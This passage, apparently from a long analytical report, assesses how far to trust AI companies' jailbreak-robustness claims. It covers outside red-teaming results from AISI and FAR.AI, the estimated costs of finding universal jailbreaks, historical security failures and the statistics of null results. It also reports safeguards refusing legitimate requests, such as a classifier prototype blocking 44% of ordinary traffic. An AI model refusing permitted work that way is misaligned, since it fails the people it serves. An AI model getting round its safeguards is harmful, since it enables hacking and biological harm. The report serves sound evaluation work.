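An outside body could solve much of this by testing the jailbreak itself and publishing its own score. Anthropic has promised to tell the government about significant jailbreaks and to share the resulting safeguards for independent testing, but it has not proposed to let anyone else make the final decision on a score.

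### GPT-5.6

OpenAI made a similar relative claim a week after Fable 5 returned. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), dated 9 July, calls the safeguards for the GPT-5.6 family OpenAI's "most robust yet". It says the safeguards on the strongest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, block about ten times as much potentially harmful hacking activity as earlier safeguards did. A filter can block more simply by being stricter with everyone, without resisting jailbreaks any better.

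According to the same system card, AISI tested the safeguards in several rounds, and OpenAI made repairs between them. AISI found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round, often within hours. Some let the model carry out long tasks, such as finding flaws and writing code to exploit them, apparently with no loss of ability. OpenAI worked to fix the specific jailbreaks before launch, but AISI expected further testing to turn up similar ones.

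AISI could read the exact policy that the filters enforced and the reasoning of the model that applied it, and it could see immediately how the filters had classified each attempt. A criminal would not have this information and would probably need much longer to find a jailbreak. OpenAI deserves credit for giving testers this much access, because it makes them more likely to find jailbreaks and makes a failure to find any stronger evidence that the filters work.

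The findings do not refute the "most robust yet" claim, because the earlier safeguards may have been even weaker. In the card's multi-turn jailbreak test, which left out the filters, GPT-5.6 Sol did about as well as GPT-5.5, so any improvement had to come from the systems around the model.

OpenAI also spent more than 700,000 hours of graphics-processor time searching automatically for universal jailbreaks. It tested the best one on CyberGym, a set of tasks that involve reproducing known software flaws. With blocking switched off, the jailbroken model completed 83.0% of the tasks, compared with 83.6% for the model without the jailbreak, so the attack hardly reduced its ability. With blocking on, the jailbroken model completed 10.0%, and after OpenAI improved the safeguards it completed none. OpenAI had fixed the weakness it found, but AISI's results suggest that its search missed others.

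The system card also explains why OpenAI worries most about universal jailbreaks. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, its monitoring system caught 80.6% of dangerous hacking conversations and 94.8% of dangerous biology ones. A hacking attack takes dozens or hundreds of steps, so the monitor should catch at least one of them unless a universal jailbreak fools it the same way each time.

Forkast noted the contrast with Fable 5, which the US government had taken offline over a jailbreak that appeared less serious. On Anthropic's proposed scale, the GPT-5.6 jailbreaks would clearly score higher for breadth than Amazon's technique. Timing may explain the different treatment. AISI reported its findings privately, and OpenAI dealt with those particular jailbreaks before the model's public release, whereas Amazon's report concerned a model already on sale. That distinction would be sensible,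 but it rewards companies for fixing known jailbreaks and leaves out AISI's warning that there were more to find.

### The price of a jailbreak

By late July outside researchers had begun to compare companies under the same conditions. FAR.AI built its leaderboard by breaking known jailbreaks into parts and writing software that recombined the parts into a very wide range of attacks. It tested four models with several hundred thousand prompts about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear, explosive and hacking threats.

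FAR.AI counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject. On a list of eight questions, that would mean at least seven. It then calculated how much an attacker using its software would have to spend to find one. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* gives these estimates:

| Model | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
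| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | $24 for hacking alone, or $58 for an attack that worked in every subject |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | Under $300 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | None found; more than $14,000 if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | None found; more than $14,000 if one exists |

FAR.AI found hundreds of reliable jailbreaks for the two weaker models. Some used parts that anyone could find online in about fifteen minutes. FAR.AI says other companies already use known defenses against every weakness it found, so Google and xAI would not need a scientific breakthrough to catch up.

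Comparing models from different companies is useful because each company usually tests a new model only against its predecessor, which doesn't show whether a rival's model is much safer. If Grok 4.5 can give the same help as Fable 5, an attacker can spend $58 on Grok 4.5 instead of $14,000 on Fable 5, and Fable 5's stronger safeguards won't protect anyone from that attacker. Strong safeguards matter most for abilities that only well-protected models have.

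FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak of GPT-5.6, although AISI had found one in every round of testing before launch. The two results are compatible, because OpenAI had since fixed the jailbreaks that AISI reported, AISI had inside information, and FAR.AI tried only combinations of known techniques. The main limit of the leaderboard is therefore that the $14,000 is probably a minimum only for an attacker who uses FAR.AI's software. An expert with a new idea might spend less.

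FAR.AI likewise describes the leaderboard as a lower bound, says that it held back some attacks, and warns that the dollar figures are not market prices. The figures are based on an attacker who makes little effort to improve the software's output. For some models, adding expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold.

*A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026), another outside study, was published while Fable 5 was offline. It tested both models with four families of automated attack and 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories, and counted an attack as successful only if a majority of three other AI models confirmed it. Both models resisted most of the attacks. Attacks that merely disguised the request almost always failed, and most of the successes came from adaptive attacks that kept revising their approach. The study concludes that an overall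 average understates the remaining weakness. These results don't contradict Anthropic's launch claims, which concerned universal jailbreaks for hacking, but they are another reason to discount the perfect score against 30 public jailbreaks.

### GPT-6 Astra

On 3 September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach what it calls the Critical level of hacking ability. This means that, with the right tools, Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. A jailbreak of Astra could therefore do more damage than one of GPT-5.6. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as "significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT‑5.6 Sol", including in longer tasks, and cites offline tests and a program of internal and external attacks.

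The published jailbreak tests leave out the classifiers, so they show what the new training achieved but not how much harder the whole product is to break.

In the first test, OpenAI used a fixed set of prompts about biology, violence and hacking, written by AI attackers that were trying to jailbreak GPT models. Refusal rates on the hacking prompts were 91.5% for Astra and 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI acknowledges that low scores are expected for its older models, because the attackers designed the prompts to beat earlier models. Jain and colleagues found that attacks seldom transfer well to a different model, so some of Astra's lead may come from the attackers having practiced on earlier models.

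OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacker that it had not used to produce training data, so Astra could not have done well on those merely by learning patterns in that attacker's prompts.

The second test is better evidence. It used attackers that conversed with the model and adapted to its answers. OpenAI had kept these attackers out of training too, and says they were quite different from the ones it had trained against. However many attempts the attackers made, Astra passed only if it resisted all of them, and it did better than the earlier models. OpenAI also reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had shown no clear improvement in a similar test two months earlier, which makes the claim about Astra more believable.

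The claim that Astra is more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol is therefore well supported for the model itself, but less so for the whole product. Astra also has much greater hacking ability. If it is harder to jailbreak but far more useful to a hacker once jailbroken, the overall risk could have risen or fallen.

AISI supplied the most revealing outside evidence at the launches of both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, but it does not get to test every model. Ticong's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that Anthropic did not let AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. Anthropic had let AISI test Mythos 5, even though it restricted both models to selected US organizations. Outsiders therefore had one less way to check Anthropic's launch claims about Mythos 5.1.

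## How often the claims held

The cases people remember overstate how often security claims fail, so a failure rate has to come from a group of claims in which someone also recorded the ones that held. Eight groups nearly meet this requirement.

| Group | Who chose the sample | Tested | Broken | Time or effort allowed | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post-quantum proposals | Bernstein counted every complete entry | 69 | 33 | About six years | Cost |
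| Text CAPTCHAs, 2011 | Bursztein and colleagues, mostly by a website's popularity | 15 | 13 | A tool that took at least a year to write | Cost, mostly implied |
| Detectors of altered images, 2017 | Carlini and Wagner, from seven recent papers | 10 | 10 | Not stated | Relative |
| Image defenses, 2018 | Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, from one conference | 9 | 7, one only partly | Not stated | Relative |
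| Image defenses, 2020 | Tramèr and colleagues, from leading conferences | 13 | 13 | Not stated | Relative |
| Language-model defenses, 2025 | Nasr and colleagues, to cover many techniques | 12 | 12 | Large computing budgets | Relative |
| AI systems, 2023 to 2025 | AISI, working with the companies | Not stated | All | 10 minutes and over 7 hours of expert time in two examples | Mixed |
| AI models, July 2026 | FAR.AI, from the leading models | 4 | 2 | Up to about $14,000 per model | Mixed |

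AISI has studied more than 30 systems but has not published how many it tried to jailbreak. In the other seven groups, attackers broke 90 of 132 products, or 68%. That average means very little because more than half of the 132 come from a single cryptography competition, and without them the rate is 90%.

### Why the rows cannot be averaged

The reviewers chose their targets in different ways. Bernstein covered the whole field. Bursztein and colleagues started from a ranking of the most visited websites, and as far as they knew, nobody had yet broken any of the 15 schemes they tested. Nasr and colleagues chose defenses for variety, and they warn that results for different defenses are not necessarily comparable.

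A reviewer who picks defenses that look weak will find a higher failure rate than one who picks at random. Suppose researchers publish 100 defenses, and an expert could break 40 of them. A reviewer reads all the papers and finds 40 defenses suspicious, including 30 weak ones and 10 sound ones. If the reviewer attacks only those 40, then 30 fail and the published failure rate is 75%, although an expert could break only 40% of all 100 defenses. A reviewer who was better at spotting weak defenses would publish an even higher rate.

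Neglect can also make a proposal look safer than it is. Among the post-quantum proposals that survived the first round, the ones NIST dropped look safer than the ones it kept, but perhaps only because fewer people attacked them. Bernstein calculates that if new attacks broke six more of the dropped proposals and none of the others, the failure rate for all 48 survivors would rise to 37.5%, above the 35.7% for NIST's choices. NIST would then appear to have chosen slightly better than chance instead of worse.

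"Broken" also means very different things from row to row. Bernstein lists 20 of his 33 breaks as demonstrated attacks. For the other 13, he estimates how many operations an attack would take, from 2³⁵, easy for a laptop, to 2¹²¹, far beyond anyone's reach. Counting only the demonstrated attacks would cut the failure rate from 48% to 29%. At the other extreme from these estimated attacks is DeCSS, a free program that let ordinary people copy DVDs.

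Some results have also changed since the reviewers finished. In *The End is Nigh*, Bursztein, Aigrain and colleagues solved all eight text CAPTCHAs they tried. One was the 2011 version of reCAPTCHA, which they read more than a fifth of the time, so the CAPTCHA row would now be at least 14 out of 15. But by their own account, reproducing their method cost more than hiring people to type the answers, so a spammer had no reason to use it.

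### Results by kind of claim

The individual cases are not a fair sample either, but sorting them shows how much the wording matters.

| Kind of claim | Held | Held only as narrowly worded | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute | One-time pad | None | Bramah's lock, the Vigenère cipher, Oracle, StrongWebmail, Bitfi |
| Cost | AES | None | The 40-quadrillion-year estimate for RSA, A5/1, Crypto-1, TEA1, Hotmail's CAPTCHA |
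| Delay | None | None | The ten-year forecast for Blu-ray's BD+ |
| Relative | Adversarial training | GPT-4, Claude Opus 4's filters, the Xbox One, Apple's Memory Integrity Enforcement | Defensive distillation |
| Null-result | None | Windows 10 S, Apple's Lockdown Mode, Anthropic's bug bounties | The GSM Association's statement that nobody else had broken A5/1 |

Only three of these claims held outright, and none of them began as marketing. The one-time pad has a mathematical proof, AES won a public contest, and adversarial training came from academics who reported a modest figure. AES counts as having held only if we overlook a published attack about four times faster than trying every key. Nobody is known to have broken Secure Channels' "unbreakable" encryption, so it would technically count too, but the company would not let experts examine it.

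Claims that a product will delay attackers hardly ever include a date. Denuvo gives none, and the BD+ forecast, which gave one, was wrong by more than nine years.

Relative claims usually hold up because they allow for breaks, though the one made for defensive distillation did not. Null results hold up because a later break doesn't change what earlier testers failed to find. The GSM Association's null result failed only because it was already false when it was made.

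A finding that no attack succeeded in a test may remain true and still be a poor predictor of how a defense will fare against later attacks. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers had held up well against human attackers, but the automated attack that the AI Security Institute introduced in February 2026 beat them.

Whether a claim held is therefore a poor guide to how long the product resisted attack. Bramah's claim failed, but his lock went unpicked for 61 years. Microsoft's claim about Windows 10 S held, although an expert took over a laptop running it in just over three hours.

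### What went with lasting

Surviving years of expert attack is the best-supported sign that a security claim will hold. Attackers broke 21 of the 69 post-quantum proposals, or 30%, in a little over a year. Over almost five more years, they broke 12 of the remaining 48, or about 6% a year. Part of that decline could come from attackers losing interest in the proposals NIST had dropped, but even among the 28 it kept, the rate was only about 9% a year. Someone who waited out that first period would have avoided nearly two thirds of the known failures, but might still have chosen SIKE, which attackers broke after more than a decade of public study.

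Publishing a design makes this kind of testing possible but does not protect a product by itself. The disc protection system AACS had a public specification, and attackers broke it within a year. In contrast, nobody has publicly broken the full version of Skipjack, a cipher that the NSA kept secret for years.

Narrow claims have a mixed record. The modest figure for adversarial training has held up. Most of the image defenses that failed had equally precise threat models, but their inventors had tested the defenses with a weak attack. Even the proof for the seL4 operating system did not cover the Spectre attack.

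Being able to update a product helps only if the defender can repair it faster than the attacker adapts. RSA's users have stayed ahead by lengthening their keys, but the owners of AACS could not replace keys fast enough. The Xbox One's boot ROM went unbroken for 12 years even though Microsoft could not change it.

The Xbox One's security may also have lasted so long partly because few attackers were motivated to break it. That protection can end suddenly, as it did for Windows 10 S when reporters asked an expert to attack it. AES, by contrast, has no publicly known practical break, even though one would be very valuable to any spy agency.

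These features overlap too much for anyone to separate their effects using a few dozen cases. For example, public designs and widely used products both get more testing.

### Whether to presume that a new claim is false

Böhme argues that we must assume exploitable flaws exist in any sufficiently large software system. He points out that in a 2024 hacking contest one man, Manfred Paul, broke into Chrome, Firefox, Safari and Edge, even though Google has its own team to look for such flaws. Böhme compares security tools to fishing nets, which are worth keeping and mending even though some fish will slip through any net.

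The case for presuming a claim false is strongest in machine learning, where reviewers broke 42 of the 44 published defenses in the table. Even if their choice of targets inflated that figure considerably, a new defense that only its inventors have tested probably doesn't do what they say. A near-perfect score on a public test is little reassurance, because Nasr and colleagues found that defenses with such scores were often among the easiest to break with a new attack.

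In cryptography the presumption is weaker, and it can become a belief that no evidence could overturn. Bernstein makes this objection to a model by Daniel Brown, in which every cipher is breakable and a break becomes more likely the longer people look for one. A broken cipher confirms the model, but an unbroken one, such as AES after 25 years of failed attacks, only means that people haven't looked for long enough.

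In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI says every leading AI model can be broken at some price, and asks whether that price is high enough to keep dangerous abilities out of the wrong hands. On this view, the 40-fold rise in the expert time that AISI needed was a success, which a table that counts only breaks doesn't show. Nasr and colleagues set a stricter standard for calling a defense robust, but they agree that filters are useful for stopping unsophisticated attackers.

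The problem with measuring security by the effort an attack takes is that this effort can drop sharply, as it did for SIKE. A jailbreak that takes an expert seven hours to find takes the next person almost no effort if the expert posts it online.

The price also depends on who measures it. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak of GPT-5.6 Sol, but AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* reports an apparently universal jailbreak that got the same model to help with cyberattacks. A buyer who took FAR.AI's $14,000 figure as the minimum for every attacker could have been misled.

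Much of this disagreement arises because people are judging different claims. A reader can reasonably presume that a claim of "unbreakable" is false and still believe that one model costs a hundred times as much to break as another. People still disagree about whether the cost measured at launch helps predict the cost a year later.

An experiment could settle whether the price of breaking a product holds up after release. Researchers would choose products by a fixed rule on release day, pay independent attackers to try to break each one on the same budget, and repeat the test one and two years later. They would have to publish the failed attacks along with the successful ones. Buyers could plan around prices that mostly held or rose as companies made repairs. If prices mostly collapsed, it would be safer to presume that every new claim will soon be false.

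Bernstein's study is a partial model for such an experiment. He used a pool of proposals that NIST had already fixed, to avoid picking groups that would give a striking result, and he published his data and scripts. He tested the optimistic hypothesis that a proposal NIST selected for the second round had at least a 90% chance of being secure. If that were true, the chance of ten or more failures among 28 would be only about 1 in 4,000.

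That calculation treats the ten failures as independent, but they were not. Four of the proposals relied on closely related mathematics and were broken together, and a single attack broke two more. Counting each of these groups as one proposal leaves six failures among 24. If the 90% figure were right, that many failures would still happen only about 3% of the time, so the figure looks too high, at least for this competition.

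Bernstein recorded whether each proposal fell below a fixed security level, so his results don't measure how quickly attacks get easier. But he suggests a way to test the presumption that new claims are false. Researchers would use the record of similar designs to predict which new ones will fail, wait some years, and then count how many failures they had predicted correctly and how many sound designs they had wrongly expected to fail.

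## How to read a robustness statement in a system card

A system card usually contains enough detail for readers to judge how far to trust a robustness claim, if they know what to look for. Presuming that every new claim is false does not help someone choose between two AI models. Each of the following questions comes from a case in which the answer was missing or people overlooked it.

### Eight questions

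1. What kind of claim is it? Microsoft's "no known ransomware" sounded like a guarantee, but it reported only that nobody had found ransomware that worked on a system that was not yet on sale. It helps to restate the sentence as one of the five kinds of claim and ask what would refute it. Nothing would refute "robust enough for a general release", Anthropic's description of Fable 5's safeguards.

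2. Which harms does it cover? Davies's team at AISI took about five hours to break one model on biological weapons and about 10 minutes on other subjects. Progress can also be limited to one subject. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, the technical report behind FAR.AI's rankings, found ten universal jailbreaks for biology in xAI's Grok 4.3 and none in Grok 4.5. In each of the other four subjects, Grok 4.5 had about as many as its predecessor or more.

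3. Did the attackers adapt to the defense? MetaSecAlign let through 2% of a fixed list of prompt injections, but attackers who adapted got through 96% of the time.

4. How skilled were the attackers, how long did they have and what could they see? Garbutt gave up on the American lock after thirty days, and Yale later picked one of the same design. The hours each person spent matter as well as the total, and so does whether testers could see which filter had stopped them.

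5. Did they test the version that went on sale? AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had flagged. The Decoder reports that OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but AISI could not check how well the final version worked. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes the released safeguards as the company's strongest set. Readers therefore had an outside result for one version and the company's word for another.

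6. Who did the testing, and could they publish what they found? Contestants who wanted the music industry's prize money in 2000 had to sign a confidentiality agreement, and a legal threat delayed Felten's paper by months. Two researchers argued in AI Frontiers in August 2026 that people who find jailbreaks still have no safe and reliable way to report them to AI companies.

7. How many harmless requests do the safeguards block? The first prototype of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers withstood thousands of hours of attack, but it refused 44% of ordinary traffic. OpenAI warns that some of the high robustness scores of its small model GPT-6 Luna may reflect a broader tendency to refuse requests, including legitimate ones.

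8. What happens after a break? When the owners of AACS blacklisted the leaked disc keys, SlySoft had another key working within days. A reader should look for how the company learns of a break, how long a repair takes and whether the repair also stops variations. For Fable 5, Anthropic keeps business customers' traffic for 30 days so that it can investigate attacks spread over many requests. In June Anthropic also said it was creating a team to monitor its main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock.

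### What existing guidance asks for

In February 2025, AISI published principles for evaluating safeguards in five steps. The first is to state which attackers and harms the safeguards have to stop, and the last is to write a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is low enough. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, several of whom worked at AISI, wrote one for an imaginary company in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025).

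The attacker in the example is a novice with less than $30,000 who spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. Experts write a list of harmful requests that such a person would need answered. Testers try to get the answers, and the company records how many requests each tester has completed after each hour of work. Because real attackers would sometimes lose their accounts, the company tells testers when it would have banned them and adds the time a real attacker would need to get back in.

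The number of hours it takes to jailbreak a model is useful because the company can compare it with the time the model's answers would save. Suppose the answers would save a novice 40 hours of research, but getting them past the safeguards takes 60 hours. The novice would do better without the model, even though it can be jailbroken. No one can make this comparison from a system card that reports only whether testers found a jailbreak.

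FAR.AI's Minimal Standard requires much less. A model that fails it lacks defenses that rival companies already use, but passing doesn't show that a model is secure. The standard's 67 jailbreak building blocks can be combined in more than 100 million ways. Timm and colleagues tested 1,000 combinations chosen at random and 500 chosen by one experienced attacker.

| | Safety case (Clymer and colleagues) | Minimal Standard (Timm and colleagues) |
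|---|---|---|
| What a good result shows | The model adds less risk than a stated limit | The model resists a sample of common attacks |
| Harmful requests | A list that represents one route to harm | 360 requests in five subjects |
| Attackers | Testers more capable than the average novice, free to adapt | A fixed set of attacks |
| Measure of effort | Hours | Dollars |
| Safeguards tested | No stronger than the released ones | Those on the public service |
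| After the test | The company keeps testing and acts before the risk passes the limit | FAR.AI tests new models as they come out |

Both approaches name the harms, measure the attacker's effort and test the model together with its filters. They differ most on adaptive attacks. Timm and colleagues left out methods that repeatedly query a model and adjust to its replies, because running them on so many combinations would have taken too many resources. They acknowledge that such methods can be particularly effective against the best-defended models. A pass is therefore weakest as evidence of robustness for those models, even though they are the most likely to pass.

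In *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, FAR.AI also asks companies to publish two sets of results, one for the model without its safeguards and one for the safeguards under attack. The first shows what an attacker could do with the model after a successful jailbreak. A weak filter on a model with no dangerous capabilities may matter less than a strong filter on one that can hack a bank.

How much effort is enough depends on the harm, so no general standard can set the amount, but a company could commit to a figure before testing. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Anthropic's rule that red-teaming must show attackers are "highly unlikely to be able to consistently elicit" seriously dangerous information. The assessment found no numerical threshold for the safeguards. Without one, the company decides what counts as "highly unlikely" after seeing the results. Herley's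 advice to say in advance what evidence would refute a claim is meant to prevent this.

### What hours without a break rule out

A null result does put a limit on how easy a product is to break, and anyone can work it out. Suppose testers find universal jailbreaks at an average rate of r per hour. The chance that they find none in T hours is

exp(−rT).

This chance falls to 5% when rT equals the natural logarithm of 20, which is almost exactly 3. After T hours without a break, the 95% upper bound on the rate is therefore

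r ≈ 3 / T.

If the true rate were any higher, a search of that length would have found something at least 95% of the time.

Anthropic reported over 3,000 hours of attacks on its first Constitutional Classifiers without a universal jailbreak. The upper bound on the rate of universal jailbreaks is therefore one per 1,000 hours. At that rate, another 3,700 hours of attacks would produce 3.7 universal jailbreaks on average.

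The public demonstration in February 2025 involved about 3,700 hours of testing. Four people passed all eight questions, and Anthropic judged that one of them had a clearly universal jailbreak. If testers find one universal jailbreak every 3,700 hours on average, a 3,000-hour search like the earlier one will still find none about 44% of the time. The February breaks therefore gave no reason to doubt the earlier report, which had given little reason to expect a week without any breaks.

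Anthropic's announcement of Fable 5 reported no universal jailbreaks in 1,000 hours of testing, which gives an upper bound of three per 1,000 hours. Three days after the launch, Anthropic described the model as "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". If 1,000 of those people each spent three hours trying to jailbreak it, the upper bound would be nine universal jailbreaks on average, though the true number could be zero.

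The calculation makes three assumptions, all of which can fail.

The first assumption is that every tester is equally skilled. Of the 1,000 random combinations that Timm and colleagues tried on Grok 4.5, 63 (about 6%) were universal jailbreaks. Of the 500 that their expert chose, 385 (77%) were. Both sets used the same building blocks, so the difference came from knowing which ones to combine. If real attackers are better than the testers, the rate of breaks will exceed 3/T.

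The calculation also assumes that hours are independent, so that a tester's fiftieth hour is no more likely to produce a break than their first. The winners of the 2025 demonstration each needed at least 33 hours. If a hundred people stop after ten hours each, they have put in 1,000 hours, but none of them has worked as long as those winners needed to. In Anthropic's first test, the active testers averaged only about 26 hours. Hours also stop being independent when testers share what they have learned, because one break then leads to others.

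Finally, the testers need to have attacked the same system that attackers will face. Fable 5's public bounty mostly measured similar filters on an older model. A company may also change its filters after the test. The bound will then overstate the risk if the company strengthened them, or understate it if the company loosened them to please honest users.

The same rule works for attempts as well as hours. Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak of Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol among their 1,000 random combinations, so the upper bound is 3 in 1,000, or 0.3%. With more than 100 million possible combinations, more than 300,000 could still work. This figure is rough because the researchers spread their sample evenly over 23 types of attack and because their automatic grader made mistakes. In a sample that people checked, it missed 23.6% of successful responses and wrongly flagged 2.3% of unsuccessful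 ones.

### What repeated attempts do to a low rate

Many system cards report an attack success rate per attempt, and a low one can look safer than it is. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

If a small fraction p of attempts succeed, an attacker has an even chance of at least one success after about 0.7/p attempts. That is 70 attempts at 1% and 700 at 0.1%. A program can make 700 attempts in an afternoon if nobody stops it.

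Real attempts are rarely independent. At one extreme, a model might always answer 1% of harmful requests and never answer the rest, so repeating a randomly chosen request 100 times would leave the chance of an answer at 1%. Claude Opus 4.5's results against repeated prompt injections fell between this extreme and full independence.

Attackers who learn from earlier attempts succeed more often on later ones, as Jain and colleagues' automated attackers did. A success rate that testers measured on first attempts will therefore understate what a persistent attacker can do.

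Account bans help the defender by limiting the number of attempts. If an attacker has a 1% chance of success per attempt, closing the account after ten failures cuts the overall chance from 63% over 100 attempts to about 10%. The chance rises again if the attacker can easily open new accounts, so a claim about bans depends on how well the company checks who is signing up.

Multiplying the chances of success at each step can also make a defender overconfident, as in Sharma and colleagues' illustration of a ten-step weapon. A universal jailbreak works at every step, so a hacker who has one avoids the exponential growth in effort that OpenAI expects when each step needs a separate jailbreak. The most useful figure in a system card is therefore the chance that attackers who can learn from earlier attempts will succeed at least once in a stated number of tries, on tasks as long as the ones that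 matter.

### Claude Fable 5's null result

Anthropic's report of "no universal jailbreaks in over 1,000 hours of testing" covers only hacking. Anthropic's later list excludes several kinds of computer crime from the filters that the bounty tested, including scams without malware and theft from cryptocurrency wallets. A method that unlocked all of these activities would not have counted against the claim, though other filters cover some of them.

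Because the bounty hunters could adapt their attacks, their failure is more informative than a perfect score on a list of old jailbreaks. It suggests that filters of this design are not easy for bounty hunters to beat across a wide range of hacking tasks. It doesn't show how Fable 5 would fare against a well-funded expert team. Anthropic's announcement also says that AISI had "made progress towards" a universal jailbreak in a brief test, and this is more useful to a worried reader than the 1,000-hour figure.

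FAR.AI's failure to break Fable 5 in July gives Anthropic's claim some outside support. But FAR.AI's researchers scored answers in ordinary chats and did not give the model tools or long tasks. Anthropic's definition of a universal jailbreak for hacking depends on long tasks, so the two null results measure different things.

Readers can also easily misjudge how much the filters affect honest users. Anthropic said that the filters triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions, but this is an average over all users. At launch the company sent most requests about biology and chemistry to the older Opus 4.8, so a biologist would have had little use of the new model for work, while a novelist might never have noticed the filters.

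Readers who want to know how much harm a future universal jailbreak would do should look at the company's monitoring and repairs. The company has described its plans for both but has published few results.

### GPT-5.6's disclosure of breaks

OpenAI's disclosure that AISI broke GPT-5.6's safeguards in every round of testing is good evidence that experts with inside access can beat them quickly. It doesn't show how long an ordinary criminal would need or how well the repairs work against new variations. Four private firms also tested the safeguards over more than a month. OpenAI says it dealt with all their findings before launch, but it doesn't disclose in the card how many there were or how serious they were.

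The number of breaks a system card reports depends on how good the testers were as well as how good the safeguards are, so comparing this card with Anthropic's doesn't show that GPT-5.6 is much the weaker product. Suppose testers with inside access find four of one model's five serious weaknesses, while testers with ordinary access find one of another model's twenty. Both companies fix the weaknesses that were found. The first card reports four breaks and the second reports one, but the first model goes on sale with one weakness and the second with nineteen.

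FAR.AI's identical tests, in which both real models held, are a better basis for comparing them than the number of failures each company disclosed.

The GPT-5.6 card also reports a tradeoff in biology, measured on the model without its filters. On a set of severe biology requests, the model responded safely 94.3% of the time, slightly less than GPT-5.5's 95.8%. Over the same period, refusals of harmless biology requests fell from 8.3% to 1.1%. Reporting both results lets readers judge the tradeoff, which scientists may welcome and biosecurity officials may not.

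### GPT-6 Astra's relative claim

The numbers behind OpenAI's claim that Astra resists jailbreaks better than GPT-5.6 Sol vary a great deal by subject. These are the refusal rates on OpenAI's fixed set of jailbreak prompts, again without the filters:

| Subject | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 5.8% | 97.3% |
| Biology, severe | 10.3% | 98.2% |
| Violence, moderate | 21.6% | 94.7% |
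| Violence, severe | 48.3% | 98.3% |
| Hacking | 59.0% | 91.5% |

The widely quoted figures are for hacking, where OpenAI considers Astra most dangerous and where the table shows the smallest improvement. The much larger improvement in biology is hard to interpret because the prompts were built to beat earlier GPT models.

The biosecurity group SecureBio tested Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol with their safeguards on. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for Sol. That improvement is much smaller than the one in OpenAI's own test, which measured something different. Astra also refused 4.7% of harmless requests, compared with 1% for Sol. In OpenAI's general test, however, Astra was less likely than earlier models to refuse harmless requests, so a biologist and an ordinary user could reach opposite conclusions about whether Astra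 refuses too much.

The restrictions on hacking also hinder people who defend computer systems. In one of OpenAI's tests, the models had to write code proving that a software flaw was exploitable, which helps defenders decide what to fix first. Astra completed 2.4% of these tasks under its standard safeguards and 92% under a special access program for vetted defenders. Part of Astra's robustness therefore depends on how well OpenAI decides whom to vet.

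The evidence is stronger for the model than for the complete product. The comparison is with an earlier version that AISI could break within hours.

Four private firms attacked Astra's safeguards and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. To meet them, a jailbreak had to unlock behavior that OpenAI's policies forbid, and OpenAI then measured how much of the model's ability survived. OpenAI's own searches did find new jailbreaks that got the model to help write exploits, and the company took steps against them. The card's account of jailbreak testing doesn't include a test by AISI, which had supplied the most damaging result for GPT-5.6, so the two cards are hard to compare. If AISI had the same access to Astra and needed weeks instead of the hours it needed before, that would support OpenAI's claim better than any of the refusal rates.
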